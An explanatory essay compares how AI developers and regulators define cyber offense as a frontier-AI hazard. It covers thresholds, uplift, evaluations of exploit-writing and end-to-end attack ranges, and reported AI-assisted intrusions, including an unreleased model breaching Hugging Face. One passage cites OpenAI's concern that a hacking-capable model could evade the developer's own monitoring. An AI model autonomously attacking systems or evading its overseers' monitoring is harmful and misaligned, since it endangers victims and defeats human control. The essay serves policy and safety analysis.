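# What counts as cyber offense among the dangers of frontier AI

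## What is cyber offense, and why do AI safety frameworks list it as a hazard?

Cyber offense is breaking into computer systems without their owners' permission in order to steal, spy, disrupt or destroy. Both states and criminals do it, and much of it is routine. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 43% of businesses and 28% of charities reported a breach or attack in the past twelve months. Those figures cover only what organisations noticed and were willing to report, so the true share is probably higher.

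Companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier AI, worry that their products could make cyberattacks worse. The models are good at reading and writing software, which is a large part of hacking. Most of these companies have published policies that list cyberattacks among a few dangers serious enough to test for, along with biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research. The companies disagree far more about where the danger begins than about what to call it.

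### The vocabulary

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker could use. Official definitions are broader. The *vulnerability* glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists well over a dozen definitions, most of which also cover weaknesses in an organisation's security procedures and internal controls. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* page, from a US centre that coordinates the handling of such flaws, attributes them to software defects, design and configuration decisions, and unexpected interactions between systems. A badly written line of code therefore counts, as does a server that requires only a password to log in.

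An exploit is code or a procedure that turns a vulnerability into unauthorized access or control. Someone can know about a vulnerability without having a working exploit for it, and many vulnerabilities never yield one.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix because the people who could fix it do not yet know about it. The term can also refer to the exploit or the attack that uses the vulnerability. TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)*, a reference article from a technology publisher, distinguishes the three, while NIST's *zero day attack* entry covers only an attack on a previously unknown vulnerability. Once the flaw becomes public, it is called an "n-day", and attackers can still use it against systems whose owners have not installed the fix. AI companies use the term "zero-day" more loosely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, wrote that nearly every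 company treats "discovery of zero-day exploits" as a major marker of danger. Strictly speaking, discovering a vulnerability and building an exploit for it are separate steps, and a model might manage the first without the second.

NIST defines malware as software or firmware intended to carry out an unauthorized process that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Examples include viruses, worms and ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them.

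### One attack from start to finish

A complete attack is a series of many steps. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' actions by their goal. In reconnaissance, the attacker gathers information for planning. Initial access means getting into the network, and privilege escalation means gaining higher-level permissions there. Lateral movement means going from one machine to others, and impact means manipulating, interrupting or destroying something. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version has fifteen such goals for enterprise networks and a separate set of twelve for industrial control systems. The number of stages depends on how an attack is described, and an older UK government guide, *Common Cyber Attacks*, uses four: survey, delivery, breach and affect.

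The ransomware attack on the British Library in October 2023 is a useful example because the library published an unusually frank review, *Learning lessons from the cyber-attack* (2024). The attack did not involve AI. According to the review, investigators found the first trace of an outsider on the network at 23:29 on Wednesday 25 October, and the first sign of movement within it three minutes later. Monitoring software blocked the activity at 00:21. The security manager, alerted at 01:15, extended the block and ran a vulnerability scan, which found nothing. A second team went through the logs, reset a password and unblocked the account. The library now believes that this visit was reconnaissance for the main attack. If so, the reconnaissance took place after the intruder had gained access, so the first two stages did not follow the textbook order.

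The attackers probably first got in through a server that outside contractors and administrators used to log in remotely. The exact method is unknown because the attackers covered their tracks and wrecked many of the machines that held the evidence. Most likely, they used a stolen login for a privileged account, perhaps obtained by phishing (sending a message that tricks someone into giving up a password) or by repeatedly guessing passwords. The server did not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The library had noted this gap as a risk in 2020 but did not fix it for reasons of practicality and cost. Its review calls the gap a likely contributor. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), was firmer. Its *Statement on British Library's 2023 ransomware attack* (2025) says the attack escalated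 because an administrator account lacked this protection.

If the attackers did steal a privileged login, they could skip much of the next stage, which is gaining privileges. This usually means turning an ordinary account into one with an administrator's powers, which a stolen administrator's account already has. The library's old and tangled network also made it easier for the intruders to move around, because it exposed more systems than a modern design would have. The gang, Rhysida, copied some 600 GB of files, including copies of 22 databases that it made using the library's own administration tools.

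The attackers encrypted data and destroyed servers, and at 07:35 on Saturday 28 October a member of the library's technology team could not get into the network. The library did not pay, and the gang put the data up for auction, then released it online. A searchable catalogue did not return until mid-January. The library said the destruction of servers hurt it more than the theft, because it had safe copies of its digital collections but no working machines on which to restore them.

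The review mentions no zero-day. The entry point is uncertain, so a zero-day cannot be ruled out entirely, but the attackers most likely needed only a password and a missing check. One case proves little about attacks in general, but this one is a problem for any definition of the hazard based on discovering new flaws.

### The same skills on both sides

Before the attack, the library had commissioned penetration tests where it thought them appropriate. A penetration test is a break-in done with the owner's consent, in which the tester looks for a way in, tries to get further, and writes up the results. An attacker might also run the kind of scan that the security manager ran that night. The owner's permission distinguishes this work from an attack, but the code doesn't show whether permission was given. An AI model asked to find the flaws in a program often cannot tell from the request who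 will use the answer.

OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that defensive and offensive work often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. It reported that its models' score on capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. Solving these challenges draws on the ability to see how a program can fail. So does the work of Aardvark, a tool OpenAI presented in the same post, which scans code for vulnerabilities and proposes repairs.

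Biology is also dual-use, since vaccine researchers and weapon-makers share textbooks, but in cyber the overlap extends to individual acts. Security engineers routinely find flaws and prove that they are exploitable, whereas hardly any honest job requires someone to assemble a working biological weapon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies, quotes one from the developer xAI that treats the two fields differently. For biology and chemistry, xAI had set a limit that its models may answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on an internal test. For cyberattacks, it was still looking for comparable steps that it could block. xAI did not give dual use as the reason, though it seems a likely one.

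Because attackers and defenders use the same skills, harm is also harder to judge. A model that finds a thousand flaws helps attackers if they exploit the flaws before defenders fix them, and helps defenders otherwise. The Frontier Model Forum therefore describes many of the policies as meant to identify capabilities that could upset the balance between attackers and defenders in the attackers' favour. Such a shift is harder to measure than what a model can do.

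### Frameworks, thresholds and uplift

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Sixteen companies promised such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had published one. METR lists the threats that each policy covers. Ten of the twelve entries include cyberattacks or cyber offense, Cohere's includes malware, and Naver's includes no cyber threat.

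The case for listing cyber offense as a hazard rests partly on past attacks. The Frontier Model Forum cites the Morris Worm, a program that spread itself across the early internet in 1988, and NotPetya, destructive malware that crippled companies around the world in 2017. It also argues that human attackers have limited expertise and time, while an autonomous system could attack many targets at once without pause and overwhelm the people defending them. The two past attacks show that software can do damage on a very large scale, but not how much AI adds, because people wrote both programs without it. At least one AI-assisted attack has already occurred, a breach of Mexican government infrastructure that MITRE added to its catalogue in October 2026.

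Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's version, which METR quotes, a model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. Developers could instead base thresholds on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or on the risk itself, which is the main concern but which nobody can estimate reliably. According to the Frontier Model Forum, capability became the usual choice as a compromise between the two.

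A monitored area carries a weaker commitment. The developer tests or studies the capability but states no level that triggers safeguards. The clearest example is Anthropic's treatment of cyber operations in version 2.2 of its policy, which was in force when METR made its comparison. Anthropic promised to consult experts, run tests and document notable results, but it set no threshold or safeguards because it wrote that the right ones were not yet clear. The Frontier Model Forum, of which Anthropic is a member, nonetheless printed the description of this area in a table of its members' cyber thresholds. A reader of the table would conclude that Anthropic had committed to act at that level, but the policy contains no such obligation.

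Uplift, the third idea, is how much more an attacker can do with a model than at a stated baseline without it. The direct way to measure it is a controlled trial in which one group attempts a task with the model, another attempts it with search engines and existing tools, and researchers compare the results. Suppose 20 of 100 novices succeed with ordinary tools and 35 of 100 succeed with the model. The uplift is then 15 percentage points. If the ordinary tools included last year's AI models, the same model might show an uplift of only two or three points, so an uplift figure means little without its baseline. There is also no agreement on how much uplift is too much. The policies use terms such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have to judge what these adjectives mean.

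### Five places to draw the line

Several kinds of body have a hand in the definition. Developers write their own frameworks. The European Union lists cyber offence among the systemic risks in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, and among US states California has written a harm-based definition into a law known as Senate Bill 53. Government evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), influence the matter in another way, since they choose the tasks on which they test models. Between them these bodies have five candidate boundaries to choose from:

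- Finding flaws: the hazard begins when a model can discover serious vulnerabilities, above all zero-days.
- Writing exploits: it begins when a model can turn a vulnerability into working access or control.
- Running whole operations: it begins when a model can carry an attack from the choice of a way in to the effect on the target, with little or no human help.
- Scaling existing attacks: it begins when a model makes familiar attacks so much cheaper or more numerous that the total harm becomes severe.
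- Attacking critical infrastructure: it begins when a model can help to strike systems on which a society depends, such as power or water, by whatever technique.

The five boundaries overlap, and the EU's code mentions all of them in one paragraph, but they can give different results for the same attack. Suppose an AI model had carried out Rhysida's attack on the British Library. On the likeliest account of how the attackers got in, a boundary at finding new flaws or writing exploits would exclude the attack. A boundary at whole operations would include it, unless the framework counts only hardened targets, meaning systems defended with competent, current security practice. In that case, the missing login check might exclude it. Under the scaling boundary, the result would depend on how many other institutions the model could have attacked the same way. Whether a national library is critical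 infrastructure is debatable.

Where a developer draws the boundary affects which tests it runs. A developer worried about software flaws will test its model on real code or capture-the-flag challenges. One worried about whole operations needs a cyber range, a simulated network on which a multi-step attack can run safely. Neither test reveals much about scaling. To assess that, a developer would want to compare the cost of an attack with and without the model.

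The definition of cyber offense also affects what safeguards restrict. OpenAI's measures include training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for abuse, and a planned program to give vetted defenders fuller access. Restrictions triggered by flaw-finding would limit the code audits that defenders want most. If only a complete autonomous attack triggers them, defenders keep their tools, but a competent criminal can get the pieces of an attack from the model one at a time and assemble them by hand.

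What a company must disclose also depends on the definition. When the British Library lost personal data, it had to notify the ICO within a legal time limit, regardless of who or what had broken in. The rules for AI developers make finer distinctions. The EU's code asks signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. California requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Its clause on cyberattacks covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It would not cover a gang that used a model as an assistant and kept a person in charge throughout, however much damage the gang did.

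## How do developers and regulators define it today?

OpenAI's thresholds combine several of the five boundaries in a sentence or two, so what counts depends on individual words such as "automating", "hardened" and "novel". Google's threshold contains none of those words and specifies only a result, more expected harm. The EU's description is largely a list of examples, while California's clause depends on whether a person was supervising the attack. These definitions quite often lead to different conclusions about the same model.

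### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) is the second version of the company's policy, following the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023). It kept the levels High and Critical but dropped "low" and "medium", which OpenAI said had played no part in its practical work.

OpenAI tracks a danger this closely only if it meets five criteria. One is that the outcome must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI. OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if the scale, the kind of attacker or the cost is new. Without that provision, the criterion would seem to rule out most cyberattacks, since criminals were running ransomware long before 2021. A familiar attack can therefore qualify if it becomes far cheaper, which means the framework includes the scaling boundary even before it sets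 any threshold.

Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might do this by automating end-to-end operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating both the discovery and the exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". OpenAI introduces these two cases with the words "including by", so they are examples, and a model that removed some other bottleneck would also reach the level. This leaves OpenAI room for judgement and makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company to its definition.

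The main clause is about scaling, and so is the harm that OpenAI attaches to it. The company worries that automation could increase the volume of existing attacks and upset the balance between offense and defense. Nothing in High requires a new kind of attack. The vulnerabilities need not be zero-days either, since an old flaw that many organisations have left unfixed is highly relevant to an operation. (OpenAI gives a further reason for the threshold, which is that a model good at hacking might get around the company's own monitoring and so hide every other risk.)

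The entry doesn't specify how much security makes a target "reasonably hardened". One could argue either way about the British Library, which had monitoring software that blocked the intruder's first visit but also a remote-access server without multi-factor authentication. The entry also doesn't specify an attacker or a baseline, although the neighbouring entry for biological and chemical weapons does both. That entry concerns help to "novice" actors, and its baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

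*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about version 2, calls the High threshold vague and objects especially to the word "automating". It argues that models might make human hackers vastly more effective well before they automate anything, which would also be frightening. The objection is a good one, because if ten criminals can do the work of a hundred, they have got past a bottleneck even if they still carry out the attacks themselves. OpenAI could answer that the words "including by" leave room for this case, but then the wording doesn't specify how much help would be enough.

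OpenAI reserves its Critical level for dangers without a ready precedent, and a model can reach it by meeting either of two conditions. The first is that the model, equipped with tools but "without human intervention", can find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into "functional" exploits. The second is that the model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

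Both conditions are demanding. "Functional" excludes a model that merely finds flaws, and "many" excludes one that breaks a single product. The whole-attack condition requires a "novel" attack, so a model could run a textbook intrusion against a well-defended bank, alone and successfully, and still fall short. OpenAI's reason for requiring novelty is that novel operations are unpredictable and scarce, and generally pose the most serious threat. The forum post says the Critical threshold sounds extremely high. It also argues that cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes when a developer keeps the model on its own servers, since small misuse will probably come to light before large misuse and the developer can then withdraw the model. That argument depends on the developer noticing in time, and it doesn't apply once someone has stolen the model.

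### The December 2025 rewording

Eight months later, in its post on cyber resilience, OpenAI explained High differently. A model now reached that level if it could write zero-day exploits that work remotely against well-defended systems, or if it could "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites, intended to have real-world effects.

This wording no longer mentions bottlenecks or scaling. The exploit criterion is stricter, since version 2 required only operationally relevant vulnerabilities, whereas the post requires a zero-day that works remotely against a well-defended system. The operations criterion is looser in one respect, because a model now counts if it helps people carry out an attack, even if it doesn't automate it. This meets the forum post's objection, at least for sophisticated intrusions, but the operation must be complex and stealthy,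 which excludes crude attacks in large numbers. The wording also names industrial targets for the first time. Version 2 mentioned industrial systems only in describing the harm from Critical.

OpenAI presented this as an explanation of the existing level and did not announce an amendment. It may be a loose paraphrase written for a wider audience. OpenAI returned to the version 2 wording in a governance document in May 2026, which suggests that the December text never replaced it. But OpenAI also said in December that it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach High, and a reader of the post would have understood that differently from a reader of the framework.

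### Has OpenAI replaced version 2?

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 18 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI had found that another model, Astra, might have reached Critical. OpenAI's own announcement that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was less definite. It said that OpenAI would "evolve" the framework and needed a broader approach, but it proposed no new thresholds.

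Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra the company's first Critical model and restated the two conditions from version 2 unchanged. OpenAI had apparently not made the update it had expected to make first.

The evidence for the designation helps show how OpenAI interprets its own wording. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working exploit chains from them. It also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it assembled a second set of 20 newer vulnerabilities. Astra again did much better than its predecessor and used two zero-days that nobody had planted there.

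All of this evidence bears on the exploit condition, but hardly any of it bears on whole attacks. It also comes from a few products, so extending it to "many hardened real-world critical systems" is an inference. The inference is reasonable, since a model that can break a modern browser can probably break much other software, but it implies that "critical systems" includes software that everybody uses as well as the computers that run power stations. OpenAI's plain-language summary also changed "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step", which is slightly easier to meet because a person might still step in occasionally.

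OpenAI was still using the High and Critical levels in November 2026. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reported that OpenAI had classified the new model as Critical and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, as High. A Russian-language report, The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, explained the Critical rating in terms close to the exploit condition. The April 2025 thresholds therefore appear to have remained in place, although other parts of OpenAI's approach were changing. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, OpenAI said it was working on a framework for the structured safety arguments it wants before training continues. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and then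 to release. Both concern how OpenAI controls a dangerous model, which doesn't require changing the point at which a model counts as dangerous.

### OpenAI's definition for regulators

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a lower scale of harm, and it also defines "cyber offense" itself, which version 2 of the Preparedness Framework does not.

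In that definition, cyber offense means the risk of enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". A model might do this by lowering barriers for malicious actors or increasing the impact of their operations. OpenAI gives finding vulnerabilities, generating exploits, operational use and scaling as examples. The document is meant to satisfy the EU's code, and these examples, together with critical systems, cover the same five boundaries.

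The definition is somewhat narrower than it looks. It lists finding a vulnerability only as one way of enabling a large-scale sophisticated attack, so the discovery alone would not be enough. The word "sophisticated" also fits poorly with "attack scaling", because many of the attacks that criminals would most like to scale up, such as trying stolen passwords on thousands of servers, are not sophisticated.

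The definition covers the whole subject, and OpenAI then divides models into three tiers:

- Tier 1 covers help equivalent to public resources, and also "material technical assistance to active cyber operations using known attack methodologies".
- Tier 2 repeats the High threshold but adds that the model must provide substantial uplift to "small organizations".
- Tier 3 repeats the two Critical conditions almost word for word.

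Tier 1 is surprisingly wide. It covers models that answer generic questions about how attacks work, as well as models that help with coordinated campaigns against several organisations or advise on how to make a campaign last longer. Tier 2's mention of small organisations identifies the attacker, which version 2 left out. It presumably refers to a small criminal group that gains the reach of a larger one.

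Tier 3's wording matches Critical's, so the evidence for rating Astra Critical would seem to put it in Tier 3 too. The May document has no higher cyber tier, but the EU's code calls for at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI could add a Tier 4, but it would have to define it as something worse than a model that can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets by itself.

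A model's tier may also reflect caution rather than a measured capability. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold but cannot establish that it has. When OpenAI cannot rule it out, it has sometimes treated the model as having crossed. This is sensible, but it means that of two models with the same label, one may have demonstrated the capability while the other was included only because the tests could not rule it out.

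California's clause covers only attacks that nobody oversees, and these may also fall under another category. OpenAI puts autonomous conduct that would be a crime such as extortion or theft under "loss of control", which is separate from cyber offense. A ransomware attack that a model ran entirely on its own could belong in both.

### Google's single threshold

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, calls its cyber threshold a critical capability level. A model reaches this level if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". A footnote defines the baseline for uplift as a world without generative AI.

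Google published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, version 2.0 in February 2025, version 3.0 that September and the current version, 3.1, on 17 April 2026. The list of changes in version 3.1 includes stronger security for models that reach the cyber level but no change to the level itself, so the level's current wording probably dates from version 3.0 or earlier.

Google's cyber threshold doesn't mention zero-days, automation or hardened targets. It also doesn't specify an attacker, so it covers a teenager and an intelligence service alike, whereas the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons specifies help to "low to medium resourced actors". The advantage of such a broad definition is that it doesn't leave out a dangerous technique just because Google failed to think of it. The drawback is that nobody can check it directly against a test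 result. Someone has to estimate how often attacks would happen with and without the model, and how bad they would be.

The phrase "at severe scale" could describe either an attack or the expected harm that a model adds, where expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. The framework gives no figure for "severe", but suppose, for illustration, that it begins at $10 billion and that a model raises the yearly chance of a $20 billion attack from 1% to 3%. The expected harm rises by $400 million, from $200 million to $600 million. The model crosses the threshold if the phrase describes the attack and the rise counts as sufficient uplift, but not if the phrase describes the added expected harm. The first reading is more natural.

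The baseline also matters more every year. Compared with a world that has no generative AI, a mediocre model could show considerable uplift in 2026, even if attackers could get the same help elsewhere for free. Google deals with this later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At that stage, it may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards. A model can therefore cross the threshold and still be released with lighter safeguards than it would otherwise need, on the grounds that it adds little to the danger. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has a similar provision, but OpenAI would have to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

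Version 3.1 introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for misalignment. It has set none for cyber but says it may add more levels. A model whose cyberattacks would cause significant but not severe harm therefore triggers nothing in the cyber section. Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels, but these are meant to warn that a model is approaching a critical level, not to cover lesser harm.

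One reason for the lighter treatment may be Google's expectations of defenders. Google recommends moderately strong protection against theft for a model that reaches the cyber level. It argues that stronger protection would probably hold back innovation too much to be worthwhile, since automated defense and social adaptation could reduce the harm. OpenAI's description of its High level reflects the opposite worry, that automation will shift the balance towards attackers. Neither framework gives figures that would show which view is right.

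### Three invented cases

Three hypothetical cases make the definitions easier to compare. In the first, a model finds zero-days in widely used software but cannot turn any of them into a working exploit. In the second, an agent uses known methods to run ransomware attacks on thousands of small firms, without help once a criminal has started it. In the third, a model explains unfamiliar equipment and drafts code for a state's hackers who are already inside a power grid's network, but the hackers make every decision.

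The table gives the most natural reading of each text, and several entries are open to argument.

| Definition | Finds zero-days, cannot exploit them | Runs ordinary ransomware on thousands of small firms | Assists a state team inside a power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High, April 2025 | Probably not: discovery without exploitation | Probably: removes a bottleneck to scaling, though the targets are weak | Probably not: helps people with one target |
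| OpenAI's High, December 2025 | No: no working exploit | No: neither a zero-day nor a complex, stealthy intrusion | Yes, if the help is meaningful |
| OpenAI's Critical | No: no working exploit | No: known methods, weak targets | No: people direct the attack |
| OpenAI's Tier 2 | Probably not: discovery without exploitation | Probably, if a small gang runs it | No: a state team is not a small organisation |
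| OpenAI's general definition, which tracks the EU's | Possibly: discovery is a listed example | Possibly: scaling is listed, but the attacks are not sophisticated | Probably: the grid is a critical system |
| Google's critical level | Depends on whether others can write the exploits | Depends on total losses and on the meaning of "high impact" | Probably, if the model makes a severe blackout more likely |
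| California's clause on cyberattacks | No: the model attacks nothing | Yes, if nobody oversees it and the damage is large enough | No: people oversee it |

The most awkward result is that the first two rows differ, though they are supposed to describe the same level. The April framework covers the ransomware agent but not the grid assistant, and the December post does the reverse. People concerned mainly with volume will prefer the framework, while those concerned mainly with sophisticated intrusions will prefer the post. OpenAI might reasonably want to cover both, but neither text clearly does.

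A model that only finds flaws is the least likely to meet these thresholds. A gap between finding and exploiting flaws is realistic. ETV Bharat reported that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and developed working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. In the same testing system, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited only 166. Leaving out models that only find flaws makes sense if exploitation is the scarce skill, and it avoids burdening defenders who need to audit their own code. It makes less sense if criminals can take newly found flaws to someone who can exploit them. Google's wording can cover that case because it is based on the resulting harm. OpenAI's "including by" might too, but one would have to argue that finding flaws was the bottleneck.

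The ransomware agent fits the main clause of OpenAI's definition of High but not its example of an automated operation, because a small firm with no security staff is hardly "reasonably hardened". Whether the agent's thousands of small attacks amount to Google's "high impact cyber attacks" depends on whether one counts them singly or as a campaign.

The grid assistant shows that a general definition can differ widely from the tiers under it. An attack on a power grid is close to the centre of what OpenAI calls cyber offense, but if the hackers use known methods, the assistant fits the description of Tier 1, which also covers generic questions about how attacks work. Google's threshold would probably include the assistant, but only if it makes a difference, and a skilled state team might have caused the blackout without it. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold at the time of METR's comparison,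 so none of the three models could have crossed one.

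## Is the hazard a single hacking skill or a complete attack?

A model can reach OpenAI's High or Critical level through either the exploits it writes or the operations it runs. Among the thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected from its members, Amazon's mentions only the discovery and exploitation of new, high-value vulnerabilities, while Meta has separate levels for complete attacks and for exploits. Meta's "Cyber 1" is the automated compromise of a whole corporate network that follows best security practice, and its "Cyber 2" is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days before defenders can patch them.

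A model can have one of these abilities without the other. It might write excellent exploits but be unable to find its way around a network once inside, or it might move easily through a badly defended network without ever finding a new flaw. Which model needs stronger safeguards depends on what has limited attackers so far.

### Why one skill might be enough

The argument for drawing the line at a single skill is that some skills are scarce. Criminal groups already know how to send phishing messages and move between machines, and they can hire people for much of what they can't do themselves. Very few can find an unknown flaw (a zero-day) in well-tested software and build a reliable exploit for it. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, notes that finding a zero-day can take months of expert research,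 and that the need for such work has tended to confine complex attacks to well-resourced groups. If a model supplies the exploit, a human team can carry out the other steps of the attack.

In early 2025, this argument was mostly about the future. Rodriguez and colleagues found that an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved only about 6% of their exploitation puzzles. A year later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself when testers directed it to and gave it network access. Anthropic also claimed that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, but most of the evidence comes from the company and the public details are limited. The count is also hard to interpret because attackers can't use every flaw.

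Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for security risks, has since measured the skill with FrontierCyber, a set of challenges in which a model has to find zero-days in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra succeeded on 39% of the challenges rated Hard, up from 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any rated Elite. The difficulty ratings are probably rough, since GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on slightly fewer of the Easy challenges (14%) than the Hard ones, but Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every level below Elite.

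AISI also used several frontier models to look for weaknesses in one of its own computer systems. For less than £150, one of them found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data. AISI's engineers could understand the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

That route took five separate steps, which makes it an awkward example of a "single" skill. Astra's attack on a hardened browser is another. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* describes how the model had to escape the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, before it could run commands on the machine. Modern exploits are often small operations themselves, so the distinction between a skill and an operation, while still useful, depends partly on where one starts and stops counting steps.

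A more serious objection is that an exploit harms nobody until someone uses it, and that many attackers, probably including the British Library's, don't need a new one. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents against government bodies and critical infrastructure. It found that the agents hadn't changed attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they targeted, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. The agents had made attackers faster and let them try more organisations and more routes of attack.

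This is good evidence about attacks in 2026 but weaker evidence about what the best models make possible, because attackers mostly weren't using them. The FBI examined attackers' copies of ARTEX, a widely abused AI hacking tool that can run on many models. It found that cheap models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek dominated, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects openly downloadable models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. If it is right, attackers who now rely on old flaws may soon be able to find new ones cheaply.

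### The arithmetic of a chain

One reason to treat the complete attack as the hazard is that a single step may do no harm on its own. A ransomware gang that gets into a network but can't reach the important machines has nothing to ransom. If an attack needs every one of its steps, a model that is good at most of them may still achieve nothing.

Suppose that an attack has *n* steps, that the model succeeds at each with probability *p*, and that the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. The whole attack then succeeds with probability *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. With 32 steps, the results are:

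| Reliability at each step | Chance that all 32 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 3% |
| 95% | about 19% |
| 99% | about 72% |

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would fail at four attacks out of five. To succeed half the time, it would need to get each step right about 98% of the time. A modest improvement in a model can therefore look like a sudden jump. Going from 95% to 99% at each step would be hard to notice in a test of single skills, but it would nearly quadruple the number of completed attacks.

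Real attacks don't follow this formula, mainly because an attacker who fails can usually try again. With one try per step, a much weaker model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time would complete a 32-step attack less than once in a thousand attempts. Three independent tries per step would raise its success rate to about 77%. Attackers can also go around an obstacle, since a network usually has more than one route to the same machine. Those who don't mind which organisation they hit can leave a difficult target for another.

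Each failed try may alert the defenders. Suppose the 80% model can retry without limit, but each failure has a chance *c* of getting it caught and permanently locked out. Its chance of getting past one step is then *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*), where *p* is its chance of succeeding on a single try. If *c* is zero, the model eventually completes every attack. If *c* is 10%, it completes about 45% of its attacks, and if *c* is 30%, about 10%. The difference comes entirely from the defence, since the model is equally skilled in all three cases.

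For *c* to be high, somebody has to both notice the failure and deal with it properly. The British Library's defenders didn't deal properly with the intruder's first visit.

Assuming independence can also mislead in the other direction. A model that lacks the knowledge one step requires will fail there on every attempt, and errors can carry over from one step to the next. Irregular built *CyScenarioBench* around whole scenarios, with branching routes and steps that depend on earlier ones, because of failures like these. *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on separate tasks but go wrong when they have to put them in order, follow a branch or repair their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that tests of separate tasks underestimate the operational risk. The failures it describes seem to support the opposite conclusion, since a model that does well on the tasks but can't combine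 them is less dangerous than its scores suggest. The gap between separate tasks and whole scenarios has narrowed in any case, with GPT-5.6 Sol averaging a 27% success rate on these scenarios and Astra 59%.

### "The Last Ones"

AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model could carry out the whole sequence of steps in an attack. It simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to complete takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could break in from outside. Experts also arranged the machines and their vulnerabilities in advance to provide a route to complete takeover.

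In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Someone counting skills would say that Opus 4.6 could do half of the attack, but someone concerned with complete operations would say that it hadn't carried one out.

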